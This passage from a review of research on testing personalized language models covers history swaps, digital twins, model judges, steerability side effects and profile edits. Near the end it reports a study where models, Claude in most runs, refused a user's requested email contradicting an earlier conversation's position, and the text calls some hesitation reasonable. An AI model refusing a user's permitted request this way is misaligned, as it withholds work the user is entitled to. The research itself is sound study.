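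The composite matched on text and category contained no articles by the user, yet it beat the model trained without histories by 1.4 points, about 60 percent of the gain from the user's own history. Topics could be considered part of who a person is, and they may be the most useful thing to know for this task, but a good test should then reward only knowledge of the topics.

The benefit of a history also depended on whether it contained the right category. Compared with hiding the history, showing the user's own articles raised accuracy by 9.7 points on the 850 test articles whose category appeared among them and lowered it by 0.7 points on the other 755. For the 183 test articles whose category appeared only in the similar user's history, accuracy was 4.6 points higher with that history than with the user's own. The model evidently favoured the categories in whatever history it received.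 This suggests that its answers depended on the history's content in a predictable direction, but that dependence has little to do with who the user is.

When the researchers replaced one or two of the six articles in the history, accuracy changed by at most about half a point, even if the new articles came from a random user. Most of the loss in accuracy came after the fourth replacement. A full swap can therefore show that a system depends strongly on the history, even if the system hardly responds when a user corrects one item.

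Swap results for individual users need particular caution because each user supplied only about five test articles. The tenth of users with the largest effects accounted for about half of the total effect, but chance could explain nearly all of this concentration, so it is little evidence that histories matter for only a few people. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, was 0.761 in the observed results and 0.758 when the researchers redistributed the results among users at random.

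### Users the model has not met

In the main experiment, 314 of the 323 test users also appeared in the training data. The model could therefore have learned how particular people's articles tend to be classified and used the history only to recognize those people. Romanova and colleagues checked this by splitting the users into two halves, training on one half, and testing on both. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost when each alternative replaced the user's own history, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

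| Replacement | Users seen in training | New users |
|---|---|---|
| A random user's history | 11.0 [8.0, 14.1] | 7.9 [5.4, 10.4] |
| No history, hidden at test time | 3.7 [1.7, 5.6] | 0.8 [−0.7, 2.3] |
| A similar user's history | 3.2 [0.9, 5.7] | 0.65 [−1.1, 2.2] |
| Composite matched on text and category | −0.1 [−1.2, 1.0] | −0.4 [−1.5, 0.5] |

For new users, swapping in a random person's history caused a loss of 7.9 points, while swapping in a similar user's history caused a loss of 0.65 points, with an interval that includes zero. The model therefore responds strongly to an unsuitable history, but there is no clear evidence that a new user's own history is better than a similar user's, or than none. The intervals are wide enough to allow a real benefit of about two points. Running only the random swap could suggest that the model relies heavily on each person's history, and running only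 the similar-user swap could suggest that it hardly matters whose history the model gets.

Another experiment supports the idea that the model had learned to recognize users. The researchers trained a version in which they replaced each user's history with a similar user's, using the same replacement every time. It scored 78.9 percent, almost as well as the version trained on users' own histories. When they gave it each user's own history, accuracy fell to 76.1 percent. The model may have used the borrowed history to identify the user, but it could also have learned from the borrowed articles themselves, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

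In a small trial on a different task, tagging films, removing a user's history and swapping it led to different conclusions. For new users, accuracy was 50.0 percent with their own history, 50.1 percent with a similar user's, 49.6 percent with a random user's and 45.1 percent with none. Removing users' own histories lowered accuracy by nearly 5 points, but replacing them with a random user's barely changed it. The invented model in the previous section would show the same pattern, because it shortens its replies for any profile. The trial used only one training run and did not include a model trained without histories, so even the benefit over no history may be inflated.

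Written profiles reach a model as text, so these results may not carry over to them if they depend on the compressed vectors. Romanova and colleagues also put the news histories directly in the prompt, with no training. Accuracy was 66.2 percent with the user's own history, 63.9 percent with a similar user's, 60.7 percent with none and 58.3 percent with a random user's. The order was the same as with the vectors, but the advantage of the user's own history over a similar user's was 2.3 points instead of 3.6. A similar user's history was enough to produce most of the gain over no history, 3.2 of 5.5 points.

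On two other tasks, adding the histories as text made the results worse. When the model predicted a product rating from one to five, its average error rose from 0.745 without a history to 1.032 with the user's own, mainly because it more often failed to reply with a number. In a removal test, this side effect is easy to mistake for the influence of the user's preferences.

### Matching one record at a time

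*Less Is Personal* also tests raw histories as text, but matches individual records instead of whole people. A record pairs a situation with what the user did in it, such as an article with the headline the user gave it. The researchers looked for records from other users that matched on topic, relevance to the current request, length and date. They did not match on what the user did, because that is where a personal preference would show.

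The test measured how much the records raised the average log-probability per token of the text the user actually produced, compared with giving the model no records. It covered six tasks, including headlines, paper titles and rewritten tweets.

- The user's own records gave a gain of 0.041 per token, which makes each token about 4 percent likelier.
- Matched records from other users gave 0.024.
- The user's own records with the actions shuffled, so that each situation came with the wrong response, gave 0.018.
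- Random records from other users gave 0.012.
- Another user's entire set of records gave 0.005.

By this measure, matched records from strangers provided 59 percent of the benefit of the user's own. They also did better than the user's own records with the actions shuffled. Both results suggest that records help largely as worked examples, showing the model what a good headline for such an article looks like. Only the remaining 0.017 could be a personal effect. With the random records as the control, that figure would have been 0.029.

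In this experiment, the model gave the user's text a slightly higher probability when all of the user's records were replaced with another person's than when it had no records. In the news experiment, however, a random history made results much worse. The studies differ in task, model and measure, so a wrong history may or may not do harm in a new setting.

The researchers found three suitable substitutes for 87.5 percent of the selected records and left out the rest. The excluded records may be the most unusual ones, and so the ones where a personal effect would be largest. If so, the matched comparison understates how much personal information matters.

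### Digital twins of real people

The models discussed so far predicted labels or short texts. In a larger body of work, a model answers survey questions as a specific person, which researchers call a digital twin. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions. GPT-4.1 received each person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters, and predicted the new ones.

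The researchers compared these full personas with an empty persona, which contained nothing about the individual, and one with 14 demographic facts such as age, education and political party. To score accuracy, they divided the distance between the twin's answer and the person's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the average from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.833. For each question, they also calculated the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones.

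| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full persona | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The model's accuracy was 0.748 with full personas and 0.734 with no information about the person, while random answers scored 0.629. The full persona therefore added only 0.014. The difference between full and demographic personas was not statistically significant.

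The correlations favour the full personas more clearly. Peng and colleagues explain how both results can hold using an example of two people with the same demographics who answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which is still one point off for each person but ranks them correctly. The individual details therefore affect the answers. However, the full personas' correlation of 0.20 is weak, and the empty persona's 0.08 comes from sources unrelated to personal information, such as people seeing different versions of a question.

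Accuracy alone would also understate how much the persona changed the model's behaviour. On average, the full twin's answers differed from the empty twin's by 0.175 of the scale, but were only 0.014 closer than the empty twin's to the person's answers. Some of that difference comes from random sampling, but the rest means that the persona affected the model's answers to a fair extent without making them much more like the person's. The full twins' answers were still closer to the empty twins' than to those of the people they represented, and they varied less than people's answers on 154 of 164 questions.

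These personas were raw survey answers. The researchers also tried a written summary of about 13,000 characters, which replaced long lists of answers with statements such as a personality score and its percentile. It performed about as well, so the format probably doesn't explain the disappointing results. Newer models available at the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall, though current models are stronger.

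The mega-study had no true-profile condition, so a poor answer could mean that the model ignored the persona or that 500 old answers carry little information about the new question. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating these explanations in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*. They had GPT-4 and three open models, all now old, fill in a personality questionnaire as particular Facebook users. Each model received the user's posts, no posts, or the user's actual scores on five personality traits. The posts did not consistently improve on the models' default answers. With the actual scores, GPT-4 gave answers that fitted them fairly well, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. So part of GPT-4's difficulty was working out the person's traits from the posts, since it could express at least some traits once it had them.

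### Removing parts of a written profile

Two studies by some of the same researchers used the mega-study's survey data, but had a language model turn each person's answers into a written profile. Both tested what happens when parts of the profile are missing.

*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) tested a profile with three sections: the person's background, how they make decisions, and what they value. Two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, used it to predict 120 answers from each of 100 people. The profile raised their accuracy by 1.27 and 1.19 percentage points, respectively, compared with the raw survey answers.

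A short text might be easier for a small model to use, regardless of its content. Ye and colleagues therefore wrote a second profile of each person, equal in length but without the three-part plan. The structured profile was still 1.05 points better with the nano model. With the mini model it was 0.57 points better, which could be due to chance. This comparison is a matched control for the form of a profile, because the person stays the same while the text changes.

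Removing the section on values lowered overall accuracy by 1.44 points in one model and 1.22 in the other. Removing the section on decision-making, which covered matters such as patience, tolerance of uncertainty and likely errors of reasoning, had no detectable effect on overall accuracy in either model. A reader would have no reason to expect that section to matter less than the others. The researchers did not replace the removed text with neutral text of the same length, so the values section may have helped partly by adding more information of a general kind.

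In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) removed parts of the profile when predicting whether a person would buy a product at a given price. A model proposed six traits that might matter and collected each person's evidence for them. The researchers then ran every prediction with and without the evidence for each trait, and kept a trait only if its evidence improved average accuracy. They kept two traits, restraint in spending and a preference for distinctive brands, which together were based on seven survey answers.

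For 30 new people and 20 new products, GPT-5.4-nano scored 57.3 percent with the full survey and 62.3 percent with the two traits and a rule for applying them. Measured against the answers people gave when asked again later, the scores were 55.8 and 62.6 percent. People agreed with their own earlier answers 85 percent of the time. The short profile gave a clear improvement, but every person's profile came with the same rule, which could account for some of the gain. Giving each person someone else's two traits while keeping the rule would show whether it did, but Deng and colleagues report no such swap.

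### When people judge the result

The tests above compare a model's output with an answer the person has already given. Many systems produce longer replies with no correct answer to compare them with, so researchers ask a judge whether the personalized reply is better than a generic one. This is also a removal test, and its outcome depends on who judges.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, collected real conversations between people and a chatbot and had a model extract short statements about each user, such as "user prefers bullet-points". Three annotators decided which statements were relevant to a new request. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then each wrote one reply with the relevant statements and one without. The annotators saw the two replies in random order and rated their preference on a five-point scale, where 3 meant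 neither was better. Because people had chosen the statements, the models couldn't fail by picking irrelevant ones.

The annotators rated the personalized reply better than the generic one in 45.4 percent of cases, and the same or worse in the other 54.6 percent. The average rating was slightly above 3 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and below 3 for some of the open models, whose replies became worse with the user's information.

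Every language model that judged the same pairs gave the personalized replies a higher average rating than the annotators did. Zhang and colleagues trace part of this difference to openings such as "Given your interest in machine learning", which mention a user's attribute without adapting the rest of the reply. Several open models gave higher ratings to replies that did this, while the annotators hardly distinguished them from other replies. Models that mentioned attributes more often in their own replies also tended to favour the practice more as judges, with a correlation of 0.90 across only five models.

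The direction of the bias varies between model judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned attributes in only 5 percent of its replies, and as a judge it marked such mentions down by 0.39 points, far more than people did. Replacing one model judge with another could therefore reverse the ranking of two systems without any change in how well they served the user.

The strongest model judges' ratings correlated with the annotators' at about 0.37. This is low, but the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325, so much of the disagreement may reflect differences of taste. The inflated averages are stronger evidence against model judges. The annotators, however, were judging on behalf of strangers, and the people whose conversations supplied the statements might have valued the replies differently.

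These ratings measure whether personalization is welcome, but a profile can govern a model's behaviour even when the result is unwelcome. If Ruth's profile mentions her work as a curator and the model brings up museums as a result, the profile has affected the reply, but she may still prefer the generic version.

Errors in the profile add to the problem, because a reply that faithfully follows a mistaken statement will be worse. Annotators found problems with 22 percent more of the statements extracted from real conversations than of those extracted from the invented conversations that many benchmarks use. In just over half of the cases they marked as uncertain, the model had generalized too far, for instance by inferring from a single translation request that someone "is learning French".

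### Few tests swap a written profile

Most of the evidence from swap tests concerns raw histories, while most of the evidence on written, inferred profiles comes from removing them.

| Study | What the model received | What the researchers removed or replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Romanova and colleagues | Raw articles, as vectors or text | Whole history removed; random and matched swaps |
| *Less Is Personal* | Raw records, as text | Records removed; random and matched swaps |
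| Peng and colleagues | Raw survey answers | All or most of the persona removed |
| Di Cursi and colleagues | Raw posts, or true trait scores | Posts removed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Written statements inferred from conversations | All statements removed |
| Ye and colleagues | Written profile inferred from a survey | Sections removed; replaced by another profile of the same person |
| Deng and colleagues | Written traits inferred from a survey | Single traits removed |

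None of these studies replaces a matched person's written, inferred profile with another person's while keeping everything else the same, though two other studies come close.

In their PRIME system (2025), Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang combine a written profile with a small set of model parameters trained for each user. They replaced both with those of other users at four levels of similarity, and every measure of performance fell, according to Romanova and colleagues. Because the parameters were replaced too, the result doesn't show how much of the loss was due to the profile.

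*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) swapped only the profiles, which described countries. Its method uses value profiles based on the World Values Survey to bring a model's answers to moral dilemmas closer to those of people in each of 20 countries. The researchers replaced each country's profile with that of a random country or the most different one available. The average error rose in all four comparisons, as expected if the profiles' content matters. However, the correct profile gave the lower error in only 10 to 12 of the 20 countries, and 10 would be expected by chance. The researchers conclude that which country a profile describes has a modest effect, and that the size of the effect depends on the underlying language model.

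## Editing the profile and checking that the right thing changes

Swapping Ruth's profile for Omar's changes every statement at once, so nobody can tell which statement caused a difference in the output. An edit test changes only one statement. It is also the test closest to ordinary use, because people who correct a profile usually correct a single line.

Suppose a researcher changes a line in Ruth's profile from "signs with her initial" to "signs with her full name". Before running the model, the researcher records which feature of the emails should change, in which direction, and which features should stay the same. They then generate many emails with each version, since two single emails could differ by chance, and measure all of these features. If the full name appears in 4 percent of emails before the edit and 90 percent after it, the intended change is 86 percentage points. If the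 emails have also grown from five lines to nine, the edit has a side effect. Rewording a line without changing its meaning is a useful control because it shows how much the output changes with wording alone.

### Value profiles and the matching test

The best evidence that a model can respond sensibly to the content of an inferred profile comes from Sorensen and colleagues. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of a person's past ratings, such as whether a comment is toxic or an action is moral, and write a value profile describing the values that would explain them. A smaller model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, then used the profile to predict the person's ratings of new items. The researchers trained Gemma but only prompted Gemini, partly because training the two together could have made the profiles harder for people to understand.

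They first measured how much a profile helps to predict a person's ratings. Write R for the person's rating, X for the item and Z for the profile. The usable information in the profile is

I_V(Z → R | X) = H_V(R | X) − H_V(R | X, Z)

H_V(R | X, Z) is the lowest average value of −log f(r | x, z) that any predictor f in a set V can reach, where f(r | x, z) is the probability it gives to the person's actual rating. H_V(R | X) is the same quantity for predictors that see only the item. V represents the models actually available, so the measure counts only information that those models can extract. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Gemma with profiles and another without, then took the difference between their losses on people neither copy had seen. Training the baseline separately avoids the inflated benefit that Romanova and colleagues found when they hid a history only at test time.

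Usable information differs from the dependence measure I(Y; Z | X), which concerns the model's own responses. If a model closely follows a profile unrelated to the person, dependence is high but usable information is close to zero.

The share of information that a profile preserves is the usable information in the profile divided by the usable information in the ratings it came from. For example, if raw ratings reduce the loss from 1.00 to 0.80 and the profile reduces it to 0.85, the profile preserves 0.15 / 0.20, or 75 percent. Sorensen and colleagues found shares above 70 percent on all four of their large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments. It mattered which model wrote the profiles, since those by two smaller Gemma models gave a significant improvement on only three of the four datasets.

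A text can carry information that isn't part of its stated meaning, as the one remaining concept did in the knee x-ray classifier. The researchers therefore ran a matching test, in which an observer saw an item, two profiles and the two sets of ratings predicted from them, and was asked which profile went with which predictions. In one case the item was choosing not to get a vaccine. One profile put the collective good above individual needs, and the other stressed individual liberty. One set of predictions gave "moral" a probability of 92 percent, and the other gave "immoral" 94 percent. Most readers would match these correctly.

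The observer, a prompted Gemini model, was right in 80 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model that did the opposite of what its profiles described would fail this test.

But the researchers chose the pairs in a way that favours success. For each item, they ran the conditioned model with 100 profiles and kept the two whose predictions differed most, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. The high accuracy therefore applies to cases where the profile had its largest effect, and correcting one line may make only a small difference. The profiles in a pair also differed in many statements at once, so a correct match could depend on only one of them.

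Another weakness is that the observer came from the same family of models as the profile writer, and may share associations with it that a human reader lacks. Accuracy was also lowest, at 80 percent, for choices between chatbot replies, the task closest to what a personalized assistant does, although that dataset was small and the model may have been undertrained. Finally, a rating has only two to seven options, which leaves little room for side effects, whereas an email can change in length, tone, vocabulary and content at once.

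### How far free text moves, and in which direction

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured side effects in free text. They asked models to rewrite passages from news stories, novels, social media posts and film synopses, with requests such as "make this slightly more formal". They used fixed formulas to score every text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The scores define each text's position in a four-dimensional space, and a rewrite is a movement from one position to another.

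Let z₀ be the scores of the original text, z* the requested scores, and ẑ the scores of the rewrite. With double bars for the length of a vector, the three measures are:

steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

miscalibration = ‖part of (z* − ẑ) along the requested movement‖ / ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = ‖part of (z* − ẑ) at right angles to the requested movement‖ / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Steering error is how far the rewrite is from the target. Miscalibration is the part of that error due to moving too far or not far enough in the requested direction, as a fraction of the requested movement. A model that returns the text unchanged has a miscalibration of 1. Orthogonality measures side effects, from 0, when all the movement was along the requested line, to 1, when none of it was.

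Suppose one of Ruth's emails scores 0.7 for length and 0.5 for formality, and she wants it much shorter but equally formal. Then z₀ = (0.7, 0.5) and z* = (0.3, 0.5). The model produces an email at (0.4, 0.2), which is shorter but also less formal.

- The steering error is the distance from (0.3, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.2), which is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32.
- The email should have become 0.4 shorter and fell 0.1 short of that, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.
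- Formality moved by 0.3 when it should not have moved, and the email moved by √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42 in all, so orthogonality is 0.3 / 0.42 = 0.71.

A test that checked only length would have found that the model did three quarters of what Ruth asked.

Chang and colleagues made 2,048 requests, each of which changed three of the four attributes and left the fourth alone. The median steering error for Llama-3.3-70B was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for scores picked at random. The model's median orthogonality was 0.718, close to the value for Ruth's email, so a typical rewrite moved about as far off the requested line as along it. Movement off the line includes both changes to the fourth attribute and changes to the three requested attributes in the wrong proportions.

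Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change but had nearly as many side effects. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.455 between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, while orthogonality improved only slightly with size. The same pattern held in the GPT, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

This happens partly because models treat some attributes as belonging together. When a request mentioned reading difficulty but not formality, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make harder texts more formal. Its median error was 0.404 when the two attributes were meant to move in the same direction and 0.535 when they were meant to move in opposite directions. This matters for personal profiles, which are most useful when a person's tastes are unusual. Someone who likes difficult but informal prose needs a profile more than someone who likes difficult, formal prose, but would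 get a worse result.

### Attempts to reduce side effects

Chang and colleagues tried three remedies, all on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. More detailed prompts lowered median miscalibration to 0.444 at best. Orthogonality stayed high with every prompt, even those that told the model not to change anything else.

The second remedy was to generate several rewrites and keep the one closest to the target. With four attempts, the small model's median steering error was 0.404, lower than that of any model with a single attempt, including GPT-4.1 at 0.429. The small model could therefore produce good rewrites, but rarely did. Doubling the attempts, up to 128, lowered the error by at most 0.031 each time. The method also needs a formula to score every attempt, and while one exists for length, there is hardly one for a dry manner.

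The third remedy was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to favour outputs that earn a high reward. Here, outputs with lower steering error earned a higher reward. The researchers simplified the task to two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, and asked the model to change only one of them. The table gives mean scores.

| Version of the model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
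|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The untrained model had few side effects mainly because it changed little. It copied the original text word for word in 13 percent of cases and was about as miscalibrated as a model that does nothing. Training on steering error cut that error by more than half and ended the copying, but did not reduce side effects. Rewarding only one kind of accuracy made the other worse.

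Training also nearly closed the gap between natural and unusual combinations, mainly by making results worse for the natural ones. Mean orthogonality, where lower is better, rose from 0.216 to 0.322 for requests that moved both attributes in the same direction and fell from 0.330 to 0.317 for requests that moved them in opposite directions.

### Newer models and stated values

Chang and colleagues tested older models on explicit requests, which are easier to follow than a line in an inferred profile. Two studies from 2026 cover more recent models, and both measure the values a model expresses in its answers, not its writing style.

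In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Pro, dilemmas that set one value against another. In one, a government proposes total surveillance of data to prevent terrorism. Each model answered neutrally, as someone who favours one value, such as a security official, and as someone who favours the other, such as a civil-rights activist. GPT-4o scored how strongly each answer expressed a given value. If the model follows the assigned viewpoint, the score should be highest for the value's supporter, lower for the neutral answer and lowest for its opponent. This order held in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, with four ties and three small reversals.

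The researchers then told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max that a single value governed their whole worldview. In all 20 trials, the named value became the most strongly expressed of ten, even when it was power or hedonism, which the models normally ranked near the bottom. So a short, emphatic text reliably moves current models in the intended direction. But a profile like Ruth's has many lines, none of which overrides the rest, and the researchers didn't test whether a model can express one value a little more strongly while leaving others alone.

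*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tested different strengths of support and rejection. It told ten models, mostly from 2025, to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects a given principle. A judge then scored each answer by ranking it among reference texts of known intensity. The paper used ranking because direct ratings had proved unreliable. With direct ratings, different judges disagreed on whether a text supported or opposed the value for 48 percent of texts, compared with 29 percent with ranking.

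The effect of the same instruction varied widely across models and values. Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 and GLM-4 shifted a long way in both directions, whereas Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved little, especially when told to reject a value. Some values, such as conformity, hardly moved in any model. Others, such as hedonism, shifted when the instruction used "values" but not when it used "rejects". Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found a similar limit using prompts that invited criticism of each value. All ten models still gave more support than criticism to universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and self-direction. An edit that adds a liking may therefore have a larger effect than one that adds an equally strong dislike.

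Kim and colleagues also specified several values at once, which is closer to a real profile. Two similar values combined roughly as intended, but when two values were opposed, one usually dominated. When they specified five values at different strengths, the one marked "strongly values" largely determined the answer, and values the model was meant to reject weakened but did not reverse. If universalism was the dominant value, conformity could fall even when the model was instructed to express slightly more of it. The effect of editing one line therefore depends on the other lines, and a test on a one-line profile may not predict it.

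### Edits to inferred profiles of film tastes

Recommender systems provide the most direct tests of editing inferred profiles. *SteerEval* had Llama-3.1-8B write a profile of each user from 50 films the user had rated. The study then edited the profile to include a request for more or less of a topic and had the same model score 100 films, half of which matched the topic. *SteerEval* tested ten users on each of 94 topics, made up of 19 genres and 75 content warnings such as "the dog dies".

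The table shows how much each edit changed the probability that a randomly chosen film on the topic ranks above a randomly chosen one that isn't on the topic. The change should be positive for "more" edits and negative for "less" edits.

| Edit and ranking method | More of the topic | Less of the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard sentence added to the profile | +0.048 | −0.027 |
| Sentence written by the model added | +0.042 | −0.020 |
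| Whole profile rewritten | +0.059 | −0.038 |
| Standard sentence added, each film labelled as on or off the topic | +0.130 | −0.168 |
| Standard sentence added, films ranked by similarity to the profile | +0.064 | +0.047 |

With the standard sentence, 89 of the 94 topics moved in the right direction for "more" and 76 for "less". But an increase of 0.048 means that a film on the topic outranked one that wasn't only about 5 percentage points more often, a difference a viewer might not notice.

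When each film's description included a label for whether it matched the topic, the same edit had almost three times the effect for "more" and six times for "less". Much of the weakness of the original effect therefore came from the model failing to identify which films the edit applied to, rather than ignoring the edit. This is a third kind of fault, besides a wrong profile and an ignored one. Ruth could run into it if she added "never mention our former sponsors" to her profile and the model had no list of them.

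Ranking by similarity failed in a different way. That method turns the profile and each film's description into vectors and puts the closest films first. The sentence "The user does not want to see mystery films" brings the profile closer to mystery films because it mentions them. The edit therefore consistently changed the ranking in the wrong direction.

*SteerEval* also checks for side effects. If a user asks for more mystery films, mysteries as a group should rise, but the order within the group should still reflect the user's other tastes. To test this, the researchers took the film each user had actually watched next and compared its rank before and after the request among the 50 films in the same group, either on the topic or off it. The film moved by less than one place on average in three of the four conditions. In the fourth, when the user asked for more of a topic and the film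 matched it, the film fell by 3.4 places. However, these films originally ranked about 20th of 50, and a random order would put them around 25th, so the original rankings had little accuracy to lose.

*SteerEval* used an off-the-shelf model, but *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* examined a small language model that its developers had fine-tuned to predict star ratings from a profile and a film's description. The researchers started with a profile that favoured romantic comedies and replaced it with one that favoured action, then with one that favoured crime. They measured the predicted ratings of 330 films, 110 from each genre.

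Both edits clearly changed the ratings, by 0.195 and 0.070 stars on average, but each raised the ratings of all three genres by about the same amount. After the switch from romance to crime, the share of crime films in the top 50 rose from 28 to 30 percent.

The predictions followed a simple pattern:

predicted rating ≈ a(profile) + b(film)

Across a grid of 25 profiles and 24 films, the profile accounted for 48.5 percent of the variation in predicted ratings, the film for 35.5 percent, and the match between the two for only 16.1 percent. An edit mainly changed a(profile), which raises or lowers the predicted ratings of all films alike. Swapping profiles and measuring predicted ratings would show that the model depended heavily on the profile text, even though the text had almost no effect on which films ranked highest.

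The researchers trace this to the training data, in which every example paired a user with a film they had chosen to watch and review. There were no mismatched pairs, so the model could do well by learning which users rate generously and which films their viewers tend to like. The researchers also changed the model's internal activity directly, until a detector that had indicated "romance" indicated "crime" with near certainty. The average rank of crime films moved by no more than 0.2 places out of 330. An edit that changes a model's internal representation of a user may therefore not change its behaviour, which has to be measured separately.

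### Edits that enter a formula

The weights-to-words method of Wojtowicz and colleagues avoids the problem by not using a language model to make the final prediction. It describes each option by its position on ten named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. A person's preferences are a list of ten weights, θ, and the probability that they choose one option over another is

P(first option) = σ(θ · u)

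where u is the difference between the two options on each dimension and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. This is a Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice. After each choice, the system shows what it would infer, for example that the person loves highly emotional films, and the person can correct it. The corrections form a second list of weights, θ̄. The system then finds the θ that minimizes

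prediction error on the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The last term penalizes distance from the person's corrections, and μ sets how heavy the penalty is. For a single dimension, the share of a small correction that reaches the final weight is μ / (h + λ + μ), where h is larger the more the choices reveal about that weight. This share is always positive, so the correction always moves the weight in the right direction. If h and μ are both 1 and λ is negligible, half of the correction reaches the final weight. With ten dimensions, the other weights may also shift a little when the model is refitted to the choices, but anyone can calculate by how much.

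A prompted language model comes with no such guarantee, because no fixed rule links a line of the profile to the response and no parameter like μ sets how much a correction counts against the rest of the prompt. The guarantee itself covers only the number labelled "emotional depth", which approximates what people mean by the words, because the system derives each dimension from a language model's judgments.

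Since the model is certain to respond to an edit, the experiments with this method instead show whether people's corrections are accurate. In the experiments, 450 participants each made 20 choices about moral dilemmas, and another 449 each made 20 choices about films. About a third made no corrections, a third could affirm or remove three inferences after each choice, and a third could set each inference on a five-step scale. The table shows how much the corrections improved the model's predictions of choices it had not been fitted to, compared with the same model without corrections.

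| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Set a level on the scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. For films, affirming or removing inferences did not improve accuracy, yet participants clearly preferred the resulting summaries of their tastes. This preference was stronger for films than for moral dilemmas, where the same kind of correction improved accuracy most. People may therefore be more satisfied with a profile they have edited even when it predicts their choices no better.

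### When old evidence contradicts the edit

In *SteerEval*, rewriting the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence, possibly because a rewrite removes older lines that conflict with the new one. Ruth's old emails can also conflict with an edit if they stay in the prompt beside her profile. Designers have a reason to keep them there, because raw examples improved the writing even when the model had a PROSE profile.

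Penaloza, Wu and Gouvert (2024), in *TEARS*, built a recommender in which the system's designer, or the user, decides how much each source counts. It turns the person's written summary into one vector, z_s, and their raw history into another, z_r, and makes recommendations from the mixture

z = α z_s + (1 − α) z_r

An edit to the summary has its full effect when α is 1, because recommendations then come only from the summary, and no effect when α is 0. The model also uses the history because recommendations based on text alone were substantially less accurate, so a user who wants full control gives up some accuracy. A prompt that contains a profile and raw examples has no such setting, and only experiments can show how much the model relies on each.

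Related experiments suggest that old evidence in the prompt can override an edited profile. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) cites work by Camassa and Shiller, who found that models can abandon an instruction when the prompt repeatedly demonstrates the opposite, and follow the demonstrated pattern instead. Scores on standard ability tests did not predict well which models would do this. The same conflict arises when a prompt contains five emails signed with an initial and a profile line that specifies a full name.

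*TEPA* (2026) tested memory systems for agents when a user's new feedback contradicted a stored profile. After a complete reversal of preferences, an agent that added new preferences to its memory without deleting old ones succeeded in 13.8 percent of cases, compared with 83.7 percent for an agent with no memory. The old profile was still about the right topic, so the system kept retrieving it. Letting the latest entry replace earlier ones helped, but the agent still did worse than with no memory. Only a version that tested new preferences before adopting them and explicitly revoked the old ones did as well as the agent with no memory. For Ruth, this suggests that a correction should remove the evidence it contradicts, or at least mark it as out of date.

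Models do worse when a conversation repeats an outdated preference. In *When Context Changes* (2026), users updated preferences such as a favourite music genre, and models sometimes answered with an old value. In one set of tests, the conversation mentioned one of the old values again, and that value made up at least 94.5 percent of the outdated answers. This percentage does not measure how often models gave outdated answers.

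Models can also openly resist a change. In *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a user and a model first developed a position on whether to rehire a man called Alex, and the user then asked for an email or announcement that contradicted it. Without the earlier conversation, five models wrote all 130 of the requested texts. With it, the results ranged from almost complete refusal to full compliance, depending on the model. Claude wrote the text in only 4 of 45 runs, and it resisted whether the user had switched towards rehiring Alex or against it. The requests were the same with and without the earlier conversation, so the history made the difference. Some hesitation is reasonable when a decision affects someone's job, and a model would have less reason to object to a new way of signing emails.

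None of these studies edits an inferred profile while leaving the person's own examples beside it, though two of the newer benchmarks contain most of what such a test would need. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) places a one-sentence correction beside a 6,000-token text containing one outdated fact. It first confirms that the model answers correctly from the corrected text alone and wrongly from the outdated text alone. Without both checks, the model might succeed without using the correction or fail for reasons unrelated to the conflict.

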